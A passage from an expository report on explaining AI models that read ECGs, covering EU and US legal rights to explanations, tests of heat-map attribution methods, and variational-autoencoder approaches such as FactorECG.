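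The European Commission's text of *Article 86* of the EU AI Act entitles a patient to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Suppose a triage network gives a woman with chest pain a low score and she waits four hours. The hospital could tell her that the software rated her risk as low, that a nurse accepted the rating, and that her normal blood pressure also counted. That would arguably satisfy the article even if the hospital didn't mention the ST segment of her ECG. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer organisation BEUC, goes further and calls for explanations that let people challenge AI decisions effectively.

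*Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), the Austrian social ministry's guide for consumers, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the right to an explanation, and the amendment did not change that date. But the right depends on a classification that takes effect only in December 2027, so it is doubtful that a patient could use it before then.

Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law gives the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, takes this to mean that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes first. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, with stricter limits on the use of health data. Article 15(1)(h) gives people subject to such decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

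The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in case C-203/22, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The court held that the controller (the organisation responsible for the data) must explain, in an intelligible way, the procedure and principles that it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the controller claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority must weigh those secrets against her rights.

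This is the closest European law comes to requiring an explanation of a single output, and the court's suggestion closely resembles a counterfactual. The phrase "actually applied" also seems to require a faithful explanation rather than a plausible one. The rule is difficult to apply to cardiology because it covers only "solely" automated decisions. In the EAGLE trial, the doctor made the final decision about the ultrasound, so it was not solely automated. But the court has read the word broadly. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, it treated a credit score as an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. A clinic would run some risk of a similar finding if it let a network's score settle who got a scan and a doctor approved every result without reading it.

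### Why reviewable reasons don't exempt ECG software in the US

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it. To qualify, the software must support health professionals' decisions and let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. Developers sometimes conclude that an explainable model needs no clearance, but this exemption does not cover ECG networks.

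The exemption also excludes software that acquires, processes or analyses a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system. An ECG machine is a signal acquisition system, so software that analyses an ECG remains a device however well its output is explained. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support software keeps the condition on images and signals, although it relaxed the agency's approach to software that offers a single recommendation.

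The two-stage detector that Zhou and colleagues built is a device as a whole, because it analyses a signal. The readable second stage alone might qualify for the exemption if it worked on diagnoses that a cardiologist had typed in, because its input would then be ordinary medical information. Congress evidently did not expect doctors to be able to check a machine's reading of a raw waveform as they can check a rule about recorded diagnoses.

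For software that counts as a medical device, the FDA's advice on transparency is not binding. In June 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles that define transparency as the clear communication of appropriate information about a machine-learning device, including its intended use, development, performance and logic. Of these four items, only logic is qualified by "when available".

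The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software goes into more detail. It recommends that manufacturers describe the model, its training and test data, and its performance in relevant subgroups, and it includes a sample model card, a short standard summary. It treats explanation tools as optional. They can make a model more transparent and increase users' confidence, but a badly designed one could mislead users, so the manufacturer should test it. Under that advice, a manufacturer that adds a heat map to its ECG software should validate the heat map too. Like all FDA guidance, the document would not bind manufacturers even in its final version.

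### What one cleared product discloses

Anumana, which works with the Mayo Clinic, received FDA clearance in 2023 for software that looks for a low ejection fraction in an ECG. The software belongs to the line of research that began with Attia's network. According to the public summary of the clearance, it takes ten seconds of a 12-lead ECG and predicts whether the ejection fraction is 40% or less, and other software displays the prediction to the doctor. The developers trained the algorithm on patients with and without a low ejection fraction, and it applies fixed thresholds to reach its result.

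The summary gives more detail about use. The software is an aid to screening adults at risk of heart failure, not a diagnostic tool on its own. Doctors should not use it on ECGs with paced rhythms, and a negative result should not rule out further tests in a high-risk patient. In the validation study, sensitivity and specificity were both about 84%, which gives a cardiologist a rough idea of how often the software will be wrong. The FDA cleared the product even though the summary does not explain which lead or wave produced a positive result, or whether the T wave mattered at all.

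The European public may see even less, because the MDR requires a published summary of safety and clinical performance only for implantable and class III devices.

### Information about the device, or reasons for one result

| Provision | Who must inform whom | What it concerns | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDR, instructions for use | Manufacturer to user | The device | In force |
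| AI Act, Article 13 | Manufacturer to hospital | The device, plus any explanation function it has | From 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer to those overseeing the device | The device, and how to interpret and override its results | From 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Hospital to patient | The AI's role in one decision, for Annex III uses only | Formally since 2 August 2026, doubtful in practice before December 2027 |
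| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Data controller to patient | How the patient's data led to one result, if the decision was solely automated | In force |
| FDA principles and draft guidance | Manufacturer to FDA and users | The device, and its logic when available | Not binding |

Only the two rows about patients concern individual decisions, and the GDPR row usually doesn't apply if a doctor reads the result and makes her own decision. In either jurisdiction, a cardiologist who wants to know why a network flagged a particular patient has no clear legal right to an explanation from the manufacturer. Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act give her an argument for such a right, but nobody can test it on a medical device before August 2028.

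## Do heat maps show what an ECG network used?

When cardiologists get an explanation for an ECG result, it is usually a heat map. Researchers also publish heat maps as evidence that a network reads ECGs sensibly, often without checking the maps themselves. *ECG-XPLAIM*, a paper on a network that detects abnormal heart rhythms, cites a systematic review by Salih and colleagues, who found that 43% of cardiology studies had not assessed the quality of their explanations and only 11% had used a numerical measure.

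### How a heat map gets its scores

The simplest heat map, called a gradient map or saliency map, colours each point of the recording by the size of its gradient. The recording is a list of voltages x₁, x₂, …, one for each moment in each lead, and f(x) is the network's output for one diagnosis. The gradient at point i, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and all the other voltages stay the same.

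Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the voltage at that point. This is the recipe behind the misleading map in the invented hospital.

Integrated Gradients compares the recording with a baseline b, often a flat line. The software moves from the baseline to the real recording in small equal steps and computes the gradient at each step. It then averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the total change in voltage at each point:

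IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the recording). Bender, Beinecke and colleagues (2022) used a flat baseline and 64 steps in *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification*. The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the outputs for the recording and the baseline.

These methods can disagree even about a very simple network. Suppose a network takes only two voltages from each beat, the height s of the ST segment and the height r of the R wave (the tall spike in the QRS complex), and outputs f = 3s + r²/2. For a patient with an ST segment raised by 0.1 millivolts and an R wave of 1 millivolt, the output is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8.

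| Method | Score for the ST segment | Score for the R wave |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.3 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, flat baseline | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, normal beat as baseline (s = 0, r = 1) | 0.3 | 0 |

All these scores are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient describes small changes. Another 0.01 millivolts on the ST segment would raise the output by 0.03, and the same change to the R wave would raise it by about 0.01. Integrated Gradients with a flat baseline divides up the whole 0.8, including the 0.5 that any healthy person with a 1-millivolt R wave would also get. With a normal beat as the baseline, it accounts for only the 0.3 that sets this patient apart and assigns all of it to the ST segment. A cardiologist who sees only the colours would look at the ST segment or the QRS complex depending on which method the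 software used.

Grad-CAM scores stretches of the recording instead of single voltages. It works on the last convolutional layer, which is where *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* applies it in a convolutional ECG network. Call the output of filter k at position t Aₖ(t). The software averages the gradient of f with respect to Aₖ(t) over all positions, which gives each filter a weight wₖ. It then adds up the weighted filter outputs at each position, sets negative totals to zero, and stretches the result to the length of the recording:

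score(t) = max(0, w₁A₁(t) + w₂A₂(t) + …)

Suppose the last layer has two filters and three positions, which cover the P wave, the QRS complex, and the ST segment together with the T wave. The first filter's outputs are 0, 1 and 2, with a weight of 0.5. The second filter's are 1, 3 and 0, with a weight of −0.1. The totals are −0.1, 0.2 and 1.0, so the map is blank over the P wave, faint over the QRS complex and strong over the ST segment and T wave. The ST segment and T wave share one score, so the map can't show which of them mattered. If the network's first layer merges the leads, Grad-CAM also gives all the leads the same score at each moment.

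Several other methods are variations on these. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the recording many times and averages the gradient maps of the noisy copies. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals as it traces the gradient back through the network, which gives sharper maps. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer before, then does the same for each earlier layer until it reaches the recording. Each neuron j passes on its share Rⱼ in proportion to what each neuron i contributed to it:

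Rᵢ←ⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) × Rⱼ

In this formula, xᵢ is the output of neuron i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection, zⱼ is the total input to neuron j, and ε is a stabiliser with the same sign as zⱼ that prevents division by a value near zero. The version with this stabiliser is called LRP-ε. In the first layer, xᵢ is the voltage, so LRP-ε tends to favour the tall parts of the trace, much as Gradient × Input does.

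### Four tests on 90 networks

Nobody can look up what a network used, so researchers test heat maps indirectly. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) applied four tests to 12 heat-map methods. They used 873,710 median beats from 192,257 patients at the University Medical Center Utrecht to train networks to recognise nine diagnoses, including atrial fibrillation and bundle branch block, a conduction fault that widens the QRS complex. For each diagnosis they trained ten networks that differed only in the seed that set their random starting weights. The networks were accurate, with an average AUROC above 0.95 for every diagnosis. The researchers computed more than 1.5 million heat maps.

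One study measured agreement between methods by correlating the maps they gave for the same network and the same ECG. A correlation of 1 means two maps have the same pattern, and 0 means they are unrelated. Two close relatives of Integrated Gradients reached 0.96, but correlations between different families of methods were all low. Gradient × Input did not correlate with the gradient map, although it starts from the same gradients. Low agreement means a hospital can't swap one method for another and expect the same explanation. It doesn't show which method is wrong, because the methods measure different things. High agreement wouldn't show that two methods were right either, because they might share a bias.

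Agreement between seeds is the correlation between maps from networks trained on the same data but started from different random weights. For most methods it was between 0.41 and 0.65. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM, had the lowest agreement at 0.29, and SmoothGrad had the highest at 0.82. Even for normal rhythm, where only a few parts of the ECG are relevant, the average was 0.57.

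Arends and colleagues treat low agreement between seeds as a defect, citing the principle that networks that compute the same function should get the same map. But networks with similar AUROCs may compute different functions. One might detect atrial fibrillation from the missing P wave in lead II and another from the same gap in V1. Faithful maps of the two would then differ, even though both networks were accurate. Arends and colleagues acknowledge that different seeds can lead to different, equally valid solutions. The test can also favour a method that ignores the network, since a map that copied the trace would agree perfectly across all ten seeds.

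Seed agreement matters most to researchers who use heat maps to look for new signs of disease. *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* describes a network that distinguished men's ECGs from women's with over 90% accuracy, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted the down-slope of the R wave as the crucial feature. *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* applied Grad-CAM to another network trained for the same task, but the maps did not consistently highlight the down-slope, and the physicians who studied them could not name any waveform that the network reliably reacted to. The second network read ten-second recordings, which may have spread the scores over many beats, so the down-slope could still be a real difference between the sexes, or it could be specific to the first network.

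Randomising a network's weights tests whether its heat maps depend on what it learned. Arends and colleagues replaced the weights of one network trained to detect atrial fibrillation with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. Once all the weights were random, the maps should not have resembled the originals. For all the methods, the correlation with the original maps fell within the first three steps, at the same rate as the AUROC, and for most it ended near zero. The correlation fell more slowly for the gradient map, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation, whose maps still partly resembled the originals when the whole network was random.

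Part of what those three methods display therefore comes from the shape of the ECG or the structure of the network. This is less surprising for Guided Backpropagation. *Explainable deep learning-based classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White electrocardiographic signals* explains that it picks out details that strongly activate the network, without focusing on a particular diagnosis. A method that passes the test could still mislead, because passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way.

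The disturbance test comes closest to measuring faithfulness. In each of 30 rounds, Arends and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring 1% of points with values interpolated from their neighbours plus a little noise, then measured the AUROC again. By the end they had altered 30% of the input. If a map marks the points the network relies on, the AUROC should drop quickly. It fell to about 0.50, which is chance, with SmoothGrad, and to about 0.65 with the gradient map, Gradient × Input and DeepLiftSHAP. Most other methods ended near 0.75. With Grad-CAM it was still 0.92, so the network did not need most of what Grad-CAM had marked as important.

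However, a fast drop in the network's confidence is hard to interpret, because no real heart produces a trace with 30% of its points replaced, and a network may fail on such a trace simply because it is unfamiliar. If a method scatters its high scores over the whole recording, replacing those points spreads the damage across the trace. A slow drop is also ambiguous, because a network that can find the same sign in several leads may lose little confidence when the sign is removed from one. It helps to compare the drop with the one caused by removing random points. In *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, removing the 20% of points with the highest scores cut the network's confidence by 42.6%, against 12.4% for random points. The maps came from Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, so those methods can find points that matter more than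 random ones to at least some networks.

No method did well on all four tests. SmoothGrad had the best seed agreement and the steepest fall in AUROC, but it was one of three methods that kept part of their pattern in a network with random weights. This may partly explain its high seed agreement, because a pattern that doesn't depend on the weights will be alike in all ten networks. A developer who ran only the disturbance test would therefore choose a method that did poorly on the randomisation test.

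### When the tests disagree

Grad-CAM did badly in Utrecht, but Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, ranked it first of 11 methods. Their network detected premature beats in eight-second, single-lead recordings. Two of their three measures compared the map with the position of the premature beat. Grad-CAM was far ahead on one of these, which measured how much of the abnormal beat the highest scores covered. On the third measure, a disturbance test, Grad-CAM practically tied with Integrated Gradients (0.888 to 0.885).

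The two studies probably got different results because their tasks differ. Marking which of ten beats is abnormal requires only a coarse map, and with one lead it doesn't matter that Grad-CAM may be unable to tell leads apart. In a median beat from eight leads, the method has to separate the ST segment from the T wave next to it. Good results on one task are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another.

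Disturbance scores also depend on the network's initial confidence. Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026), in *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, trained two identical networks on pictures of single heartbeats to detect when the heart's electrical recovery is dangerously prolonged. One was trained on plain traces and the other on traces with the area under the QT interval coloured according to a clinical risk chart. They then disturbed the regions that eight explanation methods had marked and measured how far the predicted risk fell. The explanations for the coloured version seemed far more faithful. With Guided Backpropagation, the median score was 0.62 for the coloured version and −0.12 for the plain one.

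Most of that advantage came from the network's predictions. Within the coloured version, the faithfulness score closely tracked the predicted risk, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96, probably because a predicted risk of 90% can fall much further than one of 5%, whatever is removed. When Hutchinson and colleagues compared only the 20 beats that both networks had classified correctly, the advantage disappeared, and for three methods it reversed. The at-risk beats came from 17 people at the first visit and seven at the second, so the exact figures are uncertain.

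Comparing explanations from two networks can therefore turn into comparing how confident the networks are. Comparing methods on the same network and the same ECGs, as Arends and colleagues did, avoids this problem. The test still gives almost no evidence that explanations of missed cases are faithful, which are the ones a doctor most needs explained. Guided Backpropagation's median score was 0.70 for at-risk beats that the coloured version caught, but −0.09 for those it missed.

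Expert judgment does not settle the question either. Storås, Mæland and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps*, trained a network to measure ECG intervals and amplitudes, then evaluated the maps from nine methods using both medical experts and a disturbance test. They found "considerable disagreement" between the experts' judgments and the test results. This would be expected if the experts were judging plausibility and the test was measuring something closer to faithfulness. Some methods were clearly inferior, but none was consistently best, and Storås and colleagues recommend using several. A developer could then end up with conflicting maps and choose the one that looks most sensible.

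### Maps that follow the height of the trace

Another approach is to train a network on a task where the relevant part of the ECG is known in advance. In *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024) trained networks to estimate the height of the P wave, the R wave or the T wave in each lead. A network that estimates the P wave in V1 should depend mainly on that wave in that lead. But Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and LRP gave their highest scores to the R wave when the task was to measure the P wave or the T wave. Some score on the R wave is reasonable, because the network may use it to locate the other waves in the beat. The paper is inconsistent about the fourth method, the gradient map. According to the text, it was the only method that passed in all six experiments, but according to a figure caption, all four methods favoured the QRS complex.

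Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, tested whether this bias affects diagnosis. They trained four networks on PTB-XL, a public collection of about 21,800 labelled ECGs, to detect four conditions. Atrioventricular block and ischaemia show mainly in low parts of the trace. In atrioventricular block, slow conduction from the atria to the ventricles lengthens the PR interval. In ischaemia, the heart muscle gets too little blood, which shifts the ST segment. Right and left bundle branch block change the tall QRS complex. Two cardiologists marked the relevant region for each condition according to clinical guidelines.

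Gumpfer and colleagues then computed the coverage of 13 methods over many beats from correctly detected cases. Coverage is the percentage of all positive scores that fall inside the marked region. The team also measured how closely the size of the scores followed the height of the trace.

| Method | Correlation with the height of the trace (average of four conditions) | Coverage of the ST segment in ischaemia | Coverage of the QRS complex in right bundle branch block |
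|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε with SIGN | 0.16 | 63.8% | 87.0% |
| Gradient × Input | 0.57 | 47.7% | 90.0% |
| Random numbers | 0.00 | 38.1% | 31.9% |
| Gradient | 0.07 | 32.8% | 68.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 29.0% | 96.2% |
| LRP-ε | 0.67 | 4.6% | 97.0% |

SIGN is a small modification that replaces the voltage in the calculation with its sign, +1 or −1, so that tall waves no longer get extra weight. Without it, LRP-ε looks excellent for bundle branch block, where the relevant region is also the tallest. For ischaemia it places only 4.6% of its scores on the ST segment. Gumpfer and colleagues express this relative to chance:

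normalised coverage = (coverage − random coverage) / (100 − random coverage)

For LRP-ε in ischaemia this is (4.6 − 38.1) / (100 − 38.1), or about −54%, so the method systematically highlights areas outside the region a cardiologist would examine. With SIGN the figure is 41.5%. Nine of the 13 methods fell below chance for at least one condition. The plain gradient map was one of them, although its scores barely vary with the height of the trace, so removing the height bias is not enough to keep a method above chance.

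Gumpfer and colleagues disclose that they invented SIGN, and they have published their code. They also state that coverage measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Both versions of LRP-ε explained the same network on the same recordings, so differences between networks can't explain the gap between 4.6% and 63.8%. But the gap doesn't show which version is more faithful. If the ischaemia network actually relied on the QRS complex, plain LRP-ε would be. For the invented hospital's network, the faithful map would have been evenly coloured, with a normalised coverage of about zero.

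Heat maps are more useful when researchers average them over many patients. Bender and colleagues did this with Integrated Gradients and LRP for a network trained on more than two million Brazilian ECGs. For atrial fibrillation, visible P waves got clearly negative scores, so they counted against the diagnosis, as they would for a cardiologist. A bias towards tall waves doesn't explain this, because the P wave is small. The results were similar in Chinese and German recordings. Wagner and colleagues averaged gradient maps for the 100 ECGs with the highest output for each diagnosis. For an old inferior heart attack, the maps highlighted the Q wave, a small dip at the start of the QRS complex, mostly in the leads that face the inferior wall.

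Averaging maps can help a developer notice a network that relies on the wrong part of the ECG, and it reduces the effect of any one odd map. But averaging doesn't remove a bias in the method that produces the maps. If the engineers in the invented hospital had averaged ten thousand Gradient × Input maps, they would still have seen the QRS complex highlighted and missed the ripple.

### Six levels of explanation

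As Rudin argued, even a faithful heat map doesn't show how the network used the highlighted parts of the signal. Colour on the T wave could refer to its height, its shape or the length of the QT interval. Many diagnoses depend on combinations of findings. A slightly raised ST segment in V2 and V3 can be normal, but it is worrying when leads on the opposite side of the heart show the reverse change. A heat map scores each point separately, so it cannot show such a relationship. Arends and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians rated such maps at only 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3. They propose six levels of explanation and place heat maps on the second lowest.

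| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explainability | "Atrial fibrillation: 97%" |
| 1 | Localization | A heat map over the P wave in V1 |
| 2 | Feature modulation | Artificially shortening the PR interval raises the network's confidence in a normal rhythm |
| 3 | Named features | "ST-segment elevation in V2" |
| 4 | Causal reasoning | A raised ST segment in the inferior leads, with the reverse change opposite, suggests a heart attack |
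| 5 | Expert-level explanation | The ECG findings combined with the patient's history, the medical literature and the likely course |

The scale ranks explanations by how much they offer the reader, not by how faithful they are to the network. Software that added the words "ST-segment elevation" to a misleading heat map would move from level 1 to level 3 without describing the network any more accurately.

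Arends and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals from generative models could reach levels 2 and 3, although they did not test any. Clinicians may need some persuading. *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms* (Beck and John, 2025) surveyed five clinicians, and all of them preferred a heat map to a counterfactual.

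## Can a variational autoencoder make an ECG model readable, and at what cost?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) can avoid the ambiguity of heat maps because its decoder can draw how each latent factor changes the heartbeat. A simple, readable model then makes the prediction from those factors. This combination is easier to read than a deep network but usually less accurate, and researchers disagree about how much less.

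*Generating an Explainable ECG Beat Space With Variational Auto-Encoders* (2019) used VAEs to describe single heartbeats in terms that people could interpret. But most later cardiac work refers back to FactorECG, which a team in Utrecht trained on 1.1 million ECGs in 2022.

### From a heartbeat to a prediction

The pipeline starts with the median beat. Software lines up all the beats in a recording and takes the median voltage at each moment, so one odd beat has little effect. Patlatzoglou and colleagues at Imperial College London kept eight leads because the other four can be calculated from leads I and II. Their median beat is a grid of 4,096 numbers.

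The encoder, a convolutional network with about 1.5 million parameters, turns this grid into two numbers for each factor, a mean μ and a spread σ. During training, the decoder has to rebuild the beat from z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise. Because the noise shifts each value slightly, neighbouring values have to decode into similar beats for the reconstruction to be accurate. After training, researchers use μ as the patient's value for that factor.

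To find out what a factor controls, researchers run a latent traversal. They set every factor to zero, which decodes into something close to an average beat, then vary one factor from −5 to 5 in steps of 1 and overlay the decoded beats. If only the T wave changes, from inverted to tall, the factor describes the T wave. Training pushes the values towards a bell curve with most of them between −2 and 2, so the ends of a traversal show beats that few patients have.

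The last step is a simple model, often logistic regression, which multiplies each factor by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a model for low ejection fraction uses two factors, z₁ for T-wave inversion and z₂ for the width of the QRS complex:

log-odds = −3 + 0.9 z₁ + 0.4 z₂

An average patient, with both factors at zero, has log-odds of −3, or a probability of about 5%. A patient with z₁ = 2 and z₂ = −1 has log-odds of −3 + 1.8 − 0.4 = −1.6, or about 17%. The inverted T wave raised the estimate, and the narrow QRS complex lowered it a little. This explanation is faithful to the model's last step because it is the calculation that step performs.

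The earlier steps are less transparent. A traversal shows what the decoder draws for a given factor value, but the prediction depends on the value the encoder assigned, and nobody can trace the reason for that value through 1.5 million parameters. The encoder and decoder learned to match each other on typical beats and may not match on an unusual one. A cardiologist can check this by decoding the patient's own factors and laying the rebuilt beat over the original. If the patient's raised ST segment is missing from the rebuilt beat, an explanation in terms of factors will probably leave it out too.

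### Two terms that pull against each other

Researchers usually train a variant called the β-VAE, which maximises the following quantity for each beat x:

L = E[log p(x|z)] − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the average log-probability that the decoder gives to the real beat when it works from the factors z. It rises as the rebuilt beat gets closer to the original, and in practice the software computes it from the error in the voltages. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for this patient, q(z|x), is from a fixed reference, p(z). In the reference, every factor is independent and follows a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. For a single factor, the divergence is:

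KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If the encoder gives every patient μ = 0 and σ = 1, the divergence is zero and the factor carries no information about them. If it gives a patient μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the divergence is about 3.8 nats. A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. The second term therefore penalizes the encoder for passing on information, and β sets how strongly.

A higher β makes the rebuilt beats worse because the encoder can pass on less information. It also tends to separate the factors, so that each one controls a single kind of change. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) showed this separation in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, using pictures of a blurry dot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The model spread the two positions over four factors when β was 1, but used two factors when β was 150.

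They offer two reasons for the separation. First, the blur favours smooth factors because the model does better when similar inputs sit next to each other. A smooth map can still be rotated, though, so smoothness alone would not stop a factor from mixing two kinds of change. Second, each factor has its own spread σ, so the encoder can adjust precision only factor by factor. If horizontal position needs more precision than size, the model does better with a separate factor for each.

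To avoid the blurry reconstructions, Burgess and colleagues replaced the fixed price with a target capacity C that grows during training:

L = E[log p(x|z)] − γ × |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|

Here γ sets how strictly the model must keep to the target. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) calls this version AnnealedVAE. In a test with simple shapes, Burgess and colleagues gave a model the true properties of each picture and limited how much of that information it could use. Below about 5 nats, the model used only position. It added size at around 6 nats, then the type of shape, and finally rotation, when the total was nearly 24 nats. The model first used the properties that most reduced the error in the picture.

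This rule favours the tall parts of an ECG trace, because it penalises an error in a 1-millivolt QRS complex more than an error in a 0.1-millivolt P wave. Patlatzoglou and colleagues trained ECG models at five different capacities and used the factors from each to estimate patients' ages, once with a linear model and once with a small neural network.

| Capacity (nats) | Factors in use | Typical reconstruction error (millivolts) | Age error, linear model (years) | Age error, neural network (years) |
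|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18 | 0.014 | 10.85 | 9.71 |
| 50 | 23 | 0.011 | 10.49 | 9.29 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.010 | 10.17 | 8.93 |
| 200 | 51 | 0.007 | 10.07 | 8.52 |
| 250, with a second dataset | 80 | 0.006 | 10.04 | 8.38 |

The smallest model missed QRS peaks in some leads and changes in T-wave shape, and even the largest models lost faint, rapid details. More capacity improved the age estimates of both the linear model and the neural network, but it helped the neural network more, and the gap between them grew from 1.14 to 1.66 years. The extra information was evidently in a form that a linear model could only partly use.

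### FactorECG

*Inherently explainable deep neural network-based interpretation of electrocardiograms using variational auto-encoders* (van de Leur, Bos and colleagues, January 2022) presented FactorECG as a replacement for heat maps. The team trained a β-VAE on 1,144,331 median beats from 251,473 patients at the University Medical Center Utrecht, without giving it any diagnoses. The model used 21 of its 32 available factors.

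Some factors followed familiar measurements. Factor 10 had a correlation of 0.96 with heart rate. A median beat contains no rhythm, but a fast rate shortens the QT interval and brings the previous T wave into view, and the factor reflected both changes. Correlations were weaker for the PR interval, where the best factor reached 0.62, and for QRS duration, where the best reached 0.47 (ignoring the sign).

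The rebuilt beats had an average correlation of 0.90 with the originals. The correlation was slightly higher for normal rhythms, but only 0.62 to 0.70 for suspected heart attacks with a raised ST segment and for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm. The pipeline is therefore least reliable for some of the patients who most need a correct reading. These ECGs are rare, and a VAE learns mainly from what is common in its training data.

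Van de Leur and colleagues then compared the factors with an opaque deep network on three tasks:

| Task | AUROC with FactorECG | AUROC of the deep network | Model on top of the factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 standard ECG diagnoses | 0.94 | 0.96 | Logistic regression |
| Ejection fraction below 35% | 0.90 | 0.91 | Boosted decision trees |
| Death within a year | 0.76 | 0.75 | Boosted decision trees |

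On the first task, the ECG machine's built-in rules scored 0.73. FactorECG did worse than the deep network mainly in diagnosing a thickened left ventricle and low QRS voltage. Both diagnoses depend on the height of the R wave, which the VAE did not always reconstruct correctly.

The factors also revealed a weakness in the ejection-fraction model. One of its important predictors was a raised ST segment, which suggests that the model was partly detecting patients who were having a heart attack. Such patients are common in a large hospital but rare in a screening programme, so the model might do worse in screening.

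In *Variational auto-encoders improve explainability over currently employed heatmap methods*, a reply to critics of the method, van de Leur, Hassink and van Es (2022) wrote that separating the discovery of features from the classification "does not lead to a loss in predictive performance". They also reported that ordinary measurements such as the PR interval, used alone, do not predict as well as the factors. *Quest for the ideal assessment of electrical ventricular dyssynchrony*, a review of pacing treatment for heart failure, gives some support. FactorECG scored 0.69, on the same scale as the AUROC, when ranking patients by their risk of death, a heart transplant or an implanted heart pump, compared with 0.57 for the guideline criteria.

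### Why a factor need not be a clinical finding

The β-VAE objective rewards accurate reconstruction of voltages and statistically independent factors, but includes no clinical information. Clinical findings often occur together. Bundle branch block, for example, both widens the QRS complex and changes the T wave. A VAE may put both changes into one factor, or spread one disease over several. In FactorECG, the signs of Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, in which an extra electrical pathway links the atria and ventricles, appear as a combination of factors 8 and 12.

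The number of factors also depends on the model and its training, and is not a fact about the heart. The Utrecht model used 21. One model trained on recordings from a Boston hospital used 20, while Patlatzoglou and colleagues' model, trained on recordings from the same hospital, used 51. That rose to 80 when they added a larger Brazilian dataset and raised the capacity to 250 nats. For the model with 20, Sieliwonczyk, Sau and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised feature extraction using deep learning empowers discovery of genetic determinants*, tried seven values of β from 0.1 to 10 and chose 0.25 based on reconstruction accuracy and visual inspection of the traversals. Choosing the factors that look most sensible makes them more plausible to a cardiologist without making them more accurate.

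Van de Leur and colleagues stress that a trained VAE always gives the same factors for the same ECG, which is useful for a hospital that keeps using one model. If the model is retrained, though, the factors can come out in a different order. To address this, *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) proposes a procedure for matching factors across training runs. It also describes judging the factors as especially hard when nobody knows the true sources of variation, as with ECGs.

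*CARE-ECG* (2026) takes the idea further by dividing each factor's values into bins and using the bins as evidence in a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. The meaning of an arrow from a factor to a disease depends on what the factor represents. If the factor blends a wide QRS complex with a tilted axis, the graph can't show which of them matters.

The factors are also harder to interpret when the model that uses them is not linear. In a logistic regression, one more unit of T-wave inversion adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds. In boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, the same unit might raise the risk of a patient with a wide QRS complex and lower that of a patient with a narrow one. To explain the trees, van de Leur and colleagues used SHAP scores, which divide a prediction among the inputs by averaging each input's effect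 over the orders in which the inputs could be added. SHAP is a post hoc method, so two of the three FactorECG tasks depend on the kind of explanation the pipeline was meant to replace.

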